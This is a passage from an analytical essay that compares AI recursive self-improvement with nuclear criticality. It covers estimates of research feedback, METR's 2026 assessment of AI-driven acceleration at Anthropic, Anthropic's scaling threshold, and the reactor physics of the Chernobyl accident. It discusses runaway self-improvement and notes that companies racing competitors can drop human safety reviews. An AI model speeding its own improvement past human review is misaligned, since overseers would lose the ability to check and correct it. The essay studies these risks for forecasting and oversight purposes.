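| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | Infinite in under three months |

Eth and Davidson think r must fall to zero as software nears the physical limits of the chips it runs on, so the model must stop being accurate by any date at which it predicts infinite software.

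The thresholds r = 1 and k = 1 are different. In a pile with a constant k above 1, the neutron population grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Software in the growth model does this only when r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving forever at a falling percentage rate, whereas the chain reaction in a pile with k below 1 and no outside source dies out. At r = 0.7, software grows roughly as time to the power 2.3. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, though progress can still be alarmingly fast. They calculate that if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, software would double 30 times in the first year, which they count as about five years of progress at the 2025 rate.

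The model also lacks the pile's abrupt change in behaviour at the threshold. If the first doubling takes one month, software at r = 0.99 doubles 11.6 times in the first year and software at r = 1.01 doubles 12.5 times, so someone inside the laboratory would struggle to tell the two paths apart. In the model, the second path reaches infinity, but only after twelve years.

Reactivity feedback is a closer counterpart to r. Each improvement speeds up growth when r is above 1, as it would in a reactor where rising power raised k, and slows growth when r is below 1. The match isn't exact even in the second case, because feedback in a well-designed reactor can bring k back to 1 and stop the rise.

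### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew while people did the work. The best data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field. It estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also derived a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4.

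Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrived at a lower figure. They started from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting.
- They cut it to 3, because researchers would no longer have a growing supply of chips for experiments.
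- They cut it to 1.7, because past researchers had been picking easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and the scale would now be fixed.
- They cut it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

The adjustments matter far more than the data. Leaving out only the first would give an r of about 0.6, and leaving out only the fourth would give about 2.1. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several rest on judgement, and the final figure is only 0.2 above the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their 60% is best read as uncertainty with a slight lean towards acceleration.

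They also found reasons to expect any acceleration to be gentle. A hundred researchers working at once get less done than one researcher working a hundred times as long, and extra thinking helps less when there are no extra chips to test ideas on. With both effects included, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p = 1 gives the simple version. Their median assumptions imply a p of 0.3, so at r = 1.2 each doubling would take 97% as long as the last, instead of 89%. They also let r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limits of software, so a loop that starts at r = 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the possible doublings. Even so, because full automation would give progress a large initial boost, they think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year. They put the chance of more than ten years at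 about 20%.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) challenges the form of these models. (Its r is an exponent in a different equation, so its values can't be compared with theirs.) If growth need not follow a fixed power of capability, returns measured over a limited period can't establish whether growth will run away, because returns might improve or worsen later. Such measurements are still evidence, but weaker evidence than a single value of r suggests. Fermi had an advantage because his equation for extrapolating from 54 layers to 56 came from known physics.

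### A speed-up without a runaway

The reactor comparison is more useful for the period before full automation, when people still do much of the work. Suppose, as an illustration, that human researchers act like the outside neutron source in a subcritical pile, and that each unit of research improves AI tools enough to yield k further units. If people contribute research at a rate S, the total rate is S/(1 − k), so a k of 0.5 doubles the pace people could manage alone. If the people left, each round of research would be half the size of the previous one. Even with a k of 0.9, which gives a tenfold speed-up, research would die out without them.

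Yudkowsky described a loop like this during the 2008 debate. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can apply it to itself. If the first pass lets it do 20% more in the same time, the next passes bring the total gain to 24% and then 24.8%, and the gain levels off at 25%. Another of his examples was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It could revise its own rules for finding better rules, but it eventually stopped making progress, even with Lenat helping to prune them.

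The illustration is flawed because discoveries don't disappear as neutrons do. If everyone walked out of a half-automated laboratory, the tools they had built would still work. But it does show why even a large speed-up is poor evidence of a runaway. Fermi could tell a speed-up from a runaway by holding the rod still and watching whether the pen levelled off. The equivalent test for AI would be to fix the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the share of work that AI does, then see whether the pace of research settles. AI companies keep increasing all three, so a clean test would be hard to arrange.

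### Slow steps and delayed neutrons

Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable because prompt neutrons alone can't keep the reaction going. A slow step in AI research gives the same protection only if research can't keep multiplying when researchers skip that step.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows the term "generation time" from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions for the time one trip around the loop takes. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. But a model that only redesigned its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. If so, the fastest loop is like the prompt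 neutrons in a well-run reactor, which are quick but can't sustain growth by themselves.

Building new chip factories is the slowest step, and Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it could improve without them. Eth and Davidson similarly ask whether software progress alone can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. A fixed stock would still slow research by limiting experiments. Davidson and Houlden estimate that replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, would provide 900 times as much labour but make software progress only about 8 times as fast. They assume that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, though less and less efficiently. If some experiments are unavoidable, the stock of chips would set a maximum speed for software progress, and going faster would require new factories.

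Training runs are harder to skip, since a better design is of little use until someone trains a model with it, but they can get shorter. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so an automated laboratory could use some of its gains to shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model that includes this, and still found that a year's progress could easily be more than three times the recent rate.

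*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that generation times can fall a long way but argues that they will hit a floor. A floor rules out the infinities in the table above, however much each loop adds, because only a finite number of loops fit into a finite time. If every loop multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential at machine speed once generation times reach the floor. With a floor of one month and a doubling in each loop, capability would still grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Progress could also be dangerous without accelerating, since a steady tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into every year.

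Human review is the slow step that automation threatens most directly. Davidson and Houlden's forecasts assume that nobody pauses the work to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Such pauses would slow the loop, but they protect people only while the company chooses to keep them. The research can go on without them, so a company racing a competitor can drop them. A reactor operator has no such choice about delayed neutrons, whose share depends on the fuel. Training runs also slow the loop, but better software will shorten them even if nobody intends to weaken a safeguard.

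*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times, both for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That seems worth doing even though the figures wouldn't reveal r, which nobody knows. Companies do know how long their training runs take, and a steady fall in those times would give outsiders some warning that the delays they rely on are disappearing.

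## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

The estimates of r described above are based on years in which people did nearly all the research. By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of it. From 12 August to 29 October that year, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, got an unusually close look at the effect by studying internal data at Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes the Claude models. Their central estimate, published on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

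### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits to run them.

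The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the company's tests of the model. METR got 1.9 by adding three newer models that Anthropic had not released. These were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The case for acceleration is weaker without them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration obvious, but grants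 that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump would raise the year's average without any feedback loop. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

The index may also measure the wrong thing. METR warns that it covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But the index may understate the improvement in Model 2. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably more useful inside the company than Mythos 5, an earlier model, yet it scored only 1.5 points higher, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic built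 Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in a wide range of general skills. If so, the index misses some of the gains that matter most here, because only an AI's ability to do research feeds back into research.

Benchmark scores can rise without AI getting better at real research. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His interpretation is a reason to doubt that every gain in test scores strengthens the feedback loop, but it concerns a different company and predates METR's findings.

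### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long. METR does think that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

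Taken literally, the 80% means AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Most of this speedup comes from people using AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor in October, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it took out the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and which findings they affected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions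 make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and, perhaps rightly, that they could show other companies how to go faster.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its researchers changed their minds about these bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and they are not confident in the conclusion. Thezvi turns this into the much firmer claim that there are no clear bottlenecks, and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The xenon that stopped the B Reactor is a reason for caution, because a shortage that barely matters when research moves at twice its old pace could matter a great deal at ten times the old pace.

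### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Call the yearly growth from these two sources c and a. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, then

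new a = 2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

If the two sources used to contribute equally to growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. A company would then need four to nine times the labour to get two to three times the output without more experiment compute. She raises this to perhaps tenfold, meaning each researcher works ten times as fast rather than the company having ten times the staff, because faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries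 faster.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, and before any allowance for discoveries getting harder, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies 2.6 times the labour, and its high figure of 3 implies 25 times.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the size and framing of a staff survey and cited METR's earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. The plausible range runs from 2.6 to 25, so a match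 at about 12 doesn't confirm much.

If discoveries get harder, as she argues, AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Before AI helped, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty and kept progress steady. The staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference at the new pace. If its contribution stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. Steady progress at twice the old rate therefore doesn't show that AI's contribution has levelled off.

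### Anthropic's threshold is a speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

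In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

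In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. The claim can therefore be true, Zinner observes, alongside Anthropic's judgment of 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, an assessment the company called uncertain.

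Anthropic's threshold marks a speed, though a reader coming from the reactor comparison could easily take it to mean criticality. In the earlier illustration, where human researchers act as the neutron source, a doubling corresponds to a k of only 0.5, and the 1.6-fold effect calculated above corresponds to about 0.4. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold with a loop that would die away without people. It could also have a loop that was past criticality but had only just begun to grow.

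Another measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, comes closer to tracking the share of research that AI can do, which the last section compared to uranium. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that extrapolation. A more cautious September paper by more than twenty researchers, reported by Exame, tentatively put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028.

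Even an accurate forecast of automation would leave r unknown, since progress in a fully automated laboratory could still slow down.

### Why one speed-up cannot locate the threshold

METR staff treat acceleration and runaway as separate questions. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR about a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

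A single measurement can't settle the second question, as the arithmetic of the subcritical pile shows. Suppose people contribute research at a constant rate and each unit yields k further units in the next round. With k at 0.5, the pace climbs to 1.5 times the starting rate, then 1.75, 1.88 and 1.94, and never passes 2. With k at 1.05, it reaches 2.05 after one round, 3.15 after two and 4.31 after three. A finding that research is going about twice as fast as before could therefore fit a k of 0.5 after several rounds or a k of 1.05 after one.

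Several consecutive measurements would distinguish them, provided that people and compute stayed constant in between. METR's 1.9 only compares the average for the year after October 2025 with the average for the period before. If a loop were accelerating by itself, the line would keep getting steeper within that year. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, as one would expect from such a line, but both numbers are well within the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also found that training compute grew no faster than before, but it still grew, so compute was not constant.

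Fermi was in a much better position than researchers measuring AI's contribution to AI research, because his counters directly recorded the neutrons that were multiplying. His predictions also held up better than recent forecasts of AI progress. Thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

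A research group could get a comparable reading by keeping its staff and chips fixed, using each new model as it arrived, and timing successive doublings of software. But at Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, each doubling would take only 3% to 11% less time than the last, a difference too small to detect with an index as uncertain as METR's.

Without an experiment, analysts could try to use a company's past records to correct for the growth in people and chips. They would need a history of algorithmic efficiency, compute and headcount. Anthropic gave METR all three, but the published version doesn't contain enough of this data for anyone else to attempt the correction.

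OpenAI has since released one such series. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company published figures in November showing how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and called on others to do the same. Perplexity is a form of the prediction error that scaling laws forecast, so outsiders at least have the same measurement for successive models. They would still need to know how many people and chips went into each model to tell whether an improvement came from a stronger feedback loop or a bigger budget.

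## Reactivity feedback and the Chernobyl accident

Chicago Pile-1 produced so little heat that its k depended almost entirely on the position of Weil's rod. A power reactor gets hot enough to change its own k. If heat lowers k, a small rise in power stops by itself, but if heat raises k, the rise speeds up, much as software progress does in Eth and Davidson's model when r is above 1. An example of each occurred in April 1986. On 3 April the staff of an experimental reactor in Idaho switched off its coolant pumps at full power, and it shut itself down. On 26 April a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded within seconds of an operator pressing the shutdown button.

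### How heat changes k

The fastest effect occurs inside the fuel. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain speeds and much less at the speeds in between. As the fuel heats up, its atoms vibrate faster, which widens the range of neutron speeds they absorb. Physicists call this Doppler broadening, after the effect that changes the pitch of a passing siren. The uranium-238 then absorbs more neutrons without undergoing fission, so k falls. Because fission heats the fuel directly, this happens almost as soon as power rises.

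The water responds a little later, once heat from the fuel reaches it. In an ordinary power reactor, where water is the moderator, hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which also lowers k. Boiling has a stronger effect, because steam contains far fewer atoms than the same volume of water. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity when another one per cent of the coolant's volume becomes steam.

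For modest changes, engineers treat the effect of temperature as a straight line:

ρ = ρ₀ + α × ΔT

Here ρ is the reactivity, ρ₀ is the reactivity added, for example by pulling out a control rod, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. The coefficient α is the change in reactivity per degree.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives an α of −0.000012 per degree Celsius for the fuel in the reactor that exploded. If a reactor with this coefficient is critical and an operator inserts a reactivity of 0.0006, about as much as Chicago Pile-1 had, power starts to rise. Heating the fuel by 25 degrees cancels half of the inserted reactivity, and heating it by 50 degrees cancels all of it (0.0006 − 50 × 0.000012 = 0), so the reactor is critical again. Power stays above its old level because the fuel must keep producing more heat to stay 50 degrees hotter. If the fuel had been running 500 degrees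 hotter than the coolant, power would settle about 10% above its old level.

With an α of +0.000012, the same 50-degree rise would double the reactivity to 0.0012. Power would climb faster as the fuel got hotter, with no new level at which it could settle.

The calculation has to include everything that warms up. The IAEA gives the graphite in the same reactor a coefficient of +0.00006, so a rise of 10 degrees in the graphite would cancel the effect of 50 degrees in the fuel. Graphite heats up slowly, which leaves time to compensate with the control rods, but the operators or an automatic system must make that adjustment.

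### A reactor that survives prompt criticality

The TRIGA, a research reactor made by the American company General Atomics, relies on very fast feedback. Simnad, Foushee and West (1976) explain that its designers wanted a core that could take the sudden insertion of all its spare reactivity, with the heating of the fuel ending the surge before it did any damage. The designers mixed the uranium with zirconium hydride, so that much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel itself. When the fuel heats up, the vibrating hydrogen gives some of its energy to the neutrons, which speed up and become less likely to split uranium. *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* (Stone, Sleeper and colleagues, 1959) describes this warming of the fuel, rather than the formation of steam, as the main limit on a surge.

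The first TRIGA started up in May 1958. It normally ran at no more than 250 kilowatts. According to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*, however, it could pulse to more than 1,000 megawatts, over 4,000 times as much, and return to a safe level within milliseconds.

In a pulse, heat builds up in the fuel much faster than it can escape, so the temperature overshoots. Suppose the operators raise reactivity to 0.004 above prompt criticality, and each degree of warming removes 0.0001. After 40 degrees of warming, the prompt neutrons can no longer sustain the chain reaction by themselves, and power peaks. But power is enormous at its peak, and as it falls it heats the fuel by roughly another 40 degrees, leaving the reactor about as far below prompt criticality as it started above it.

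A surge that went twice as far beyond prompt criticality would heat the fuel twice as much, and any fuel fails if it gets hot enough. The designers therefore also had to limit how much reactivity anyone could insert.

### Switching off the pumps at full power

Argonne National Laboratory's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) used fast neutrons, metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, by Planchon, Golden and colleagues, describes two tests on 3 April 1986. Both started from full power and were run without a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that normally shuts down a reactor in an emergency.

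In the first test, the staff switched off the main coolant pumps. The sodium slowed and got hotter, and the core expanded. More neutrons escaped through the slightly wider gaps between its parts, and k fell below 1. The core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped. In the second test, the staff left the main pumps running but stopped the flow that carried heat away from the reactor's sodium. *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant to large steam pressure* reports that the sodium entering the core warmed by only about 45 degrees before fission practically ceased. Argonne National Laboratory says the temperature was stable and close to normal within ten minutes in both tests.

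*Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* mainly credits the metal fuel. Most power reactors use a ceramic oxide, which conducts heat poorly and gets far hotter than the coolant. When power falls, oxide fuel cools a great deal, and the reduced Doppler broadening adds reactivity when the reactor needs to lose it. Metal fuel conducts heat well and runs only a little hotter than the sodium coolant, so it adds much less reactivity as it cools. A negative coefficient in the fuel can therefore make it harder for a reactor to shut itself down after losing its coolant flow.

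The staff had approached full power gradually. In May 1985 they switched off the pumps at reduced power, and the results agreed well with advance computer predictions, according to *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II*.

The tests soon became an argument for reactors of this type. Till (1987), in *The Integral Fast Reactor*, contrasted them with the accident at Chernobyl, which happened 23 days later. Idaho National Laboratory says that the tests simulated the failures behind Chernobyl and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This is wrong about Chernobyl, where the pumps were still delivering water when power surged. The tests had shown that EBR-II could survive a loss of cooling, but not that it could survive a sudden large insertion of reactivity.

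Still, the tests are the best evidence that a reactor can stay safe without anyone noticing a problem or deciding what to do. The thermal expansion of metal needs no sensor or electricity, and the staff could not have disabled it the way they could disable the scram before the tests.

### Why steam raised reactivity in the RBMK

The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to remove heat. The water flowed up through about 1,660 tubes containing the fuel and boiled on the way. Because the graphite did nearly all of the slowing, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When some of the water turned to steam, the graphite went on slowing neutrons, but the water absorbed fewer of them. That raised k, which produced more heat and more steam.

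The strength of this effect changed as the fuel aged. Chernobyl's Unit 1 began with 215 extra absorbers to offset the high reactivity of fresh fuel. Removing them let the plant get more energy out of its fuel, but by the time only 39 remained, the measured void coefficient had gone from slightly negative to strongly positive.

INSAG-7, the report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, gives calculated figures for the effect of steam on reactivity. Each extra percentage point of steam lowered reactivity by 0.00013 in a core with fresh fuel, but raised it by 0.0002 to 0.00025 in a core with the usual mixture of old and new fuel. Losing all the water from the mixed core would add four to five times the reactivity needed to go from criticality to prompt criticality. On those figures, turning a fifth to a quarter of the coolant volume into steam would be enough to make a critical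 reactor prompt critical, if nothing else changed.

The designers had expected a much milder effect. In their analysis of a burst coolant pipe, reactivity rose at first but became negative as the rest of the water boiled away, which shut the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 instead showed reactivity rising until all the water had boiled away.

At normal high power, the RBMK was still stable against quick changes, because the Doppler effect in the fuel outweighed the effect of steam. At low power the balance could reverse, because when a core contains very little steam, a little extra heat produces a disproportionate volume of steam. Nobody had calculated or measured the coefficients below half power, and no rule prohibited running the reactor at those levels. An RBMK's stability depended on its power, the age of its fuel and the position of its control rods, as well as on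 its design.

### The accident on 26 April 1986

The operators of Unit 4 planned to test a safety system. If the plant lost its outside electricity, a turbine still spinning under its own momentum was supposed to power the pumps briefly. Engineers should have checked this before the unit opened in 1983. The test plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts, compared with 3,200 at full power.

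The operators began reducing power early on 25 April. At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April, while they were switching between automatic control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. Soviet officials first attributed this to an operator's mistake, but later investigators could not find the cause. Xenon was building up, as it had in the B Reactor at Hanford, and the operators had to pull out more and more control rods to keep the reactor going. They raised power to only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

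The reactor had 211 control and safety rods. Under the rules, operators had to shut it down if the rods in the core were equivalent to fewer than 15 fully inserted ones. A calculation made after the accident put the number at eight just before the test. The operators probably didn't know this, because the equipment that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They also thought the rule was meant to help them keep power even across the core. Nobody had told them that withdrawing rods strengthened the effect of steam and weakened the emergency shutdown system.

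All eight main pumps were running instead of the usual six. There was hardly any steam in the core, but the water entering it was only about three degrees below boiling, so a slight rise in power could produce a lot of steam near the bottom. (Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed part of this account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He denied that the high flow of water had brought it closer to boiling and made the reactor unstable.)

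At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was powering slowed too, and the flow of water fell by 10% to 15% over 35 seconds. This produced a little more steam, but the Soviet commission whose report forms part of INSAG-7 found no rise in power during this time. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

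As the rods started down, they at first increased reactivity at the bottom of the core. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung a length of graphite, about 4.5 metres long by the dimensions in the report, though accounts of the accident often call it a "tip". Its normal purpose was to keep water out of the space that the absorber left when operators raised it, because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. With a rod fully raised, the graphite was in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod descended, the graphite pushed that water out, which caused the increase in reactivity. At the rod's speed of 0.4 metres per second, this would take about three seconds. The alarms for a rapid rise in power came on at 01:23:43.

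The absorbers entering at the top did not cancel this effect, because the core was so large that its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. Power surged in the lower half and the water there boiled, which increased reactivity further. In one set of Soviet calculations, total power after six and a half seconds was either 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on small differences in how power was initially distributed through the core. From 200 megawatts, that is about two or four times full power, much of it concentrated in one part of the core.

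The fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it. The enclosure could withstand the steam from two broken tubes, but more than two had burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. As the core lost its water, reactivity rose again. The directors of three Soviet nuclear institutes later wrote that the accident had ended in a runaway on prompt neutrons. Two workers died that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

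Aydin and colleagues, who compare AI training with early reactor design, describe Chernobyl as a case in which added safety devices failed. That understates the problem, because the shutdown system added to the hazard it was meant to remove. Operators could rely on it only when enough control rods were already in the core, which also made an emergency easier to control. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, pressing the shutdown button would have strongly reduced reactivity. With 15 rods, the reduction would have been weak for the first six seconds, and with seven, the system would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

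### How the blame moved from operators to design

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the main cause of the accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. The advisory group found this plausible and largely repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear spokesmen also emphasised human error while trying to reassure the public that nothing similar could happen in their own countries.

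By 1992 the group had learned that several of the supposed violations were within the rules. No rule had banned running below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps at once. The operators had blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, but at low power the rules required them to do so. INSAG-1 had claimed this signal would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 says the signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, since it would have sent the same rods into the core.

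The designers had also known about the rods. Tests in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 revealed the problem. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The Soviet commission described how the conditions for the accident could have arisen without any mistake by the operators. If a reactor at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, automatically cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts after a fault, the build-up of xenon could use up the margin within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down after that could have led to the same accident. This scenario is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disaster required an extraordinary series of violations.

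INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, who had broken the rule about the rods and changed the test plan on the spot when they couldn't reach the intended power. The advisory group also thought the operators had withdrawn the rods too far for a quick shutdown, even if the rods had been well designed.

It is also uncertain whether the rods started the surge. The institute that designed the RBMK calculated that their effect was too small to damage the fuel without some other disturbance, such as a pump problem. The Soviet commission rejected this conclusion because small changes in the assumed starting conditions greatly altered the results. The advisory group considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but argued that their exact role hardly mattered, because a flaw capable of destroying a reactor needed fixing whether or not it had caused this accident.

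Officials told the group that Soviet engineers had made extensive changes to the remaining RBMKs. They added 80 to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2% to 2.4%, which reduced the effect of steam on reactivity. New control rods no longer had a column of water beneath them to push out, and they entered the core in 12 seconds instead of 18. A separate set of 24 fast rods could act within 2.5 seconds. Operators now had to keep the equivalent of 43 to 48 rods in the core during steady operation, shut down the reactor if the number fell to 30, and keep power above 700 megawatts.

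Some of these improvements depended on how operators used them. The advisory group warned that if operators kept the richer fuel in the reactor for longer, the effect of steam on reactivity would grow again.

### Heat that feedback cannot remove

Negative feedback acts only on the chain reaction, just as a brake on AI research would slow the arrival of new models without making existing ones any safer. The fragments left by fission are radioactive, and they go on heating the fuel after fission has stopped. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a fraction of the reactor's previous power, is

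P/P₀ = 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of running, decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and a little under 0.5% after a day. In a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, the last figure means about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour.

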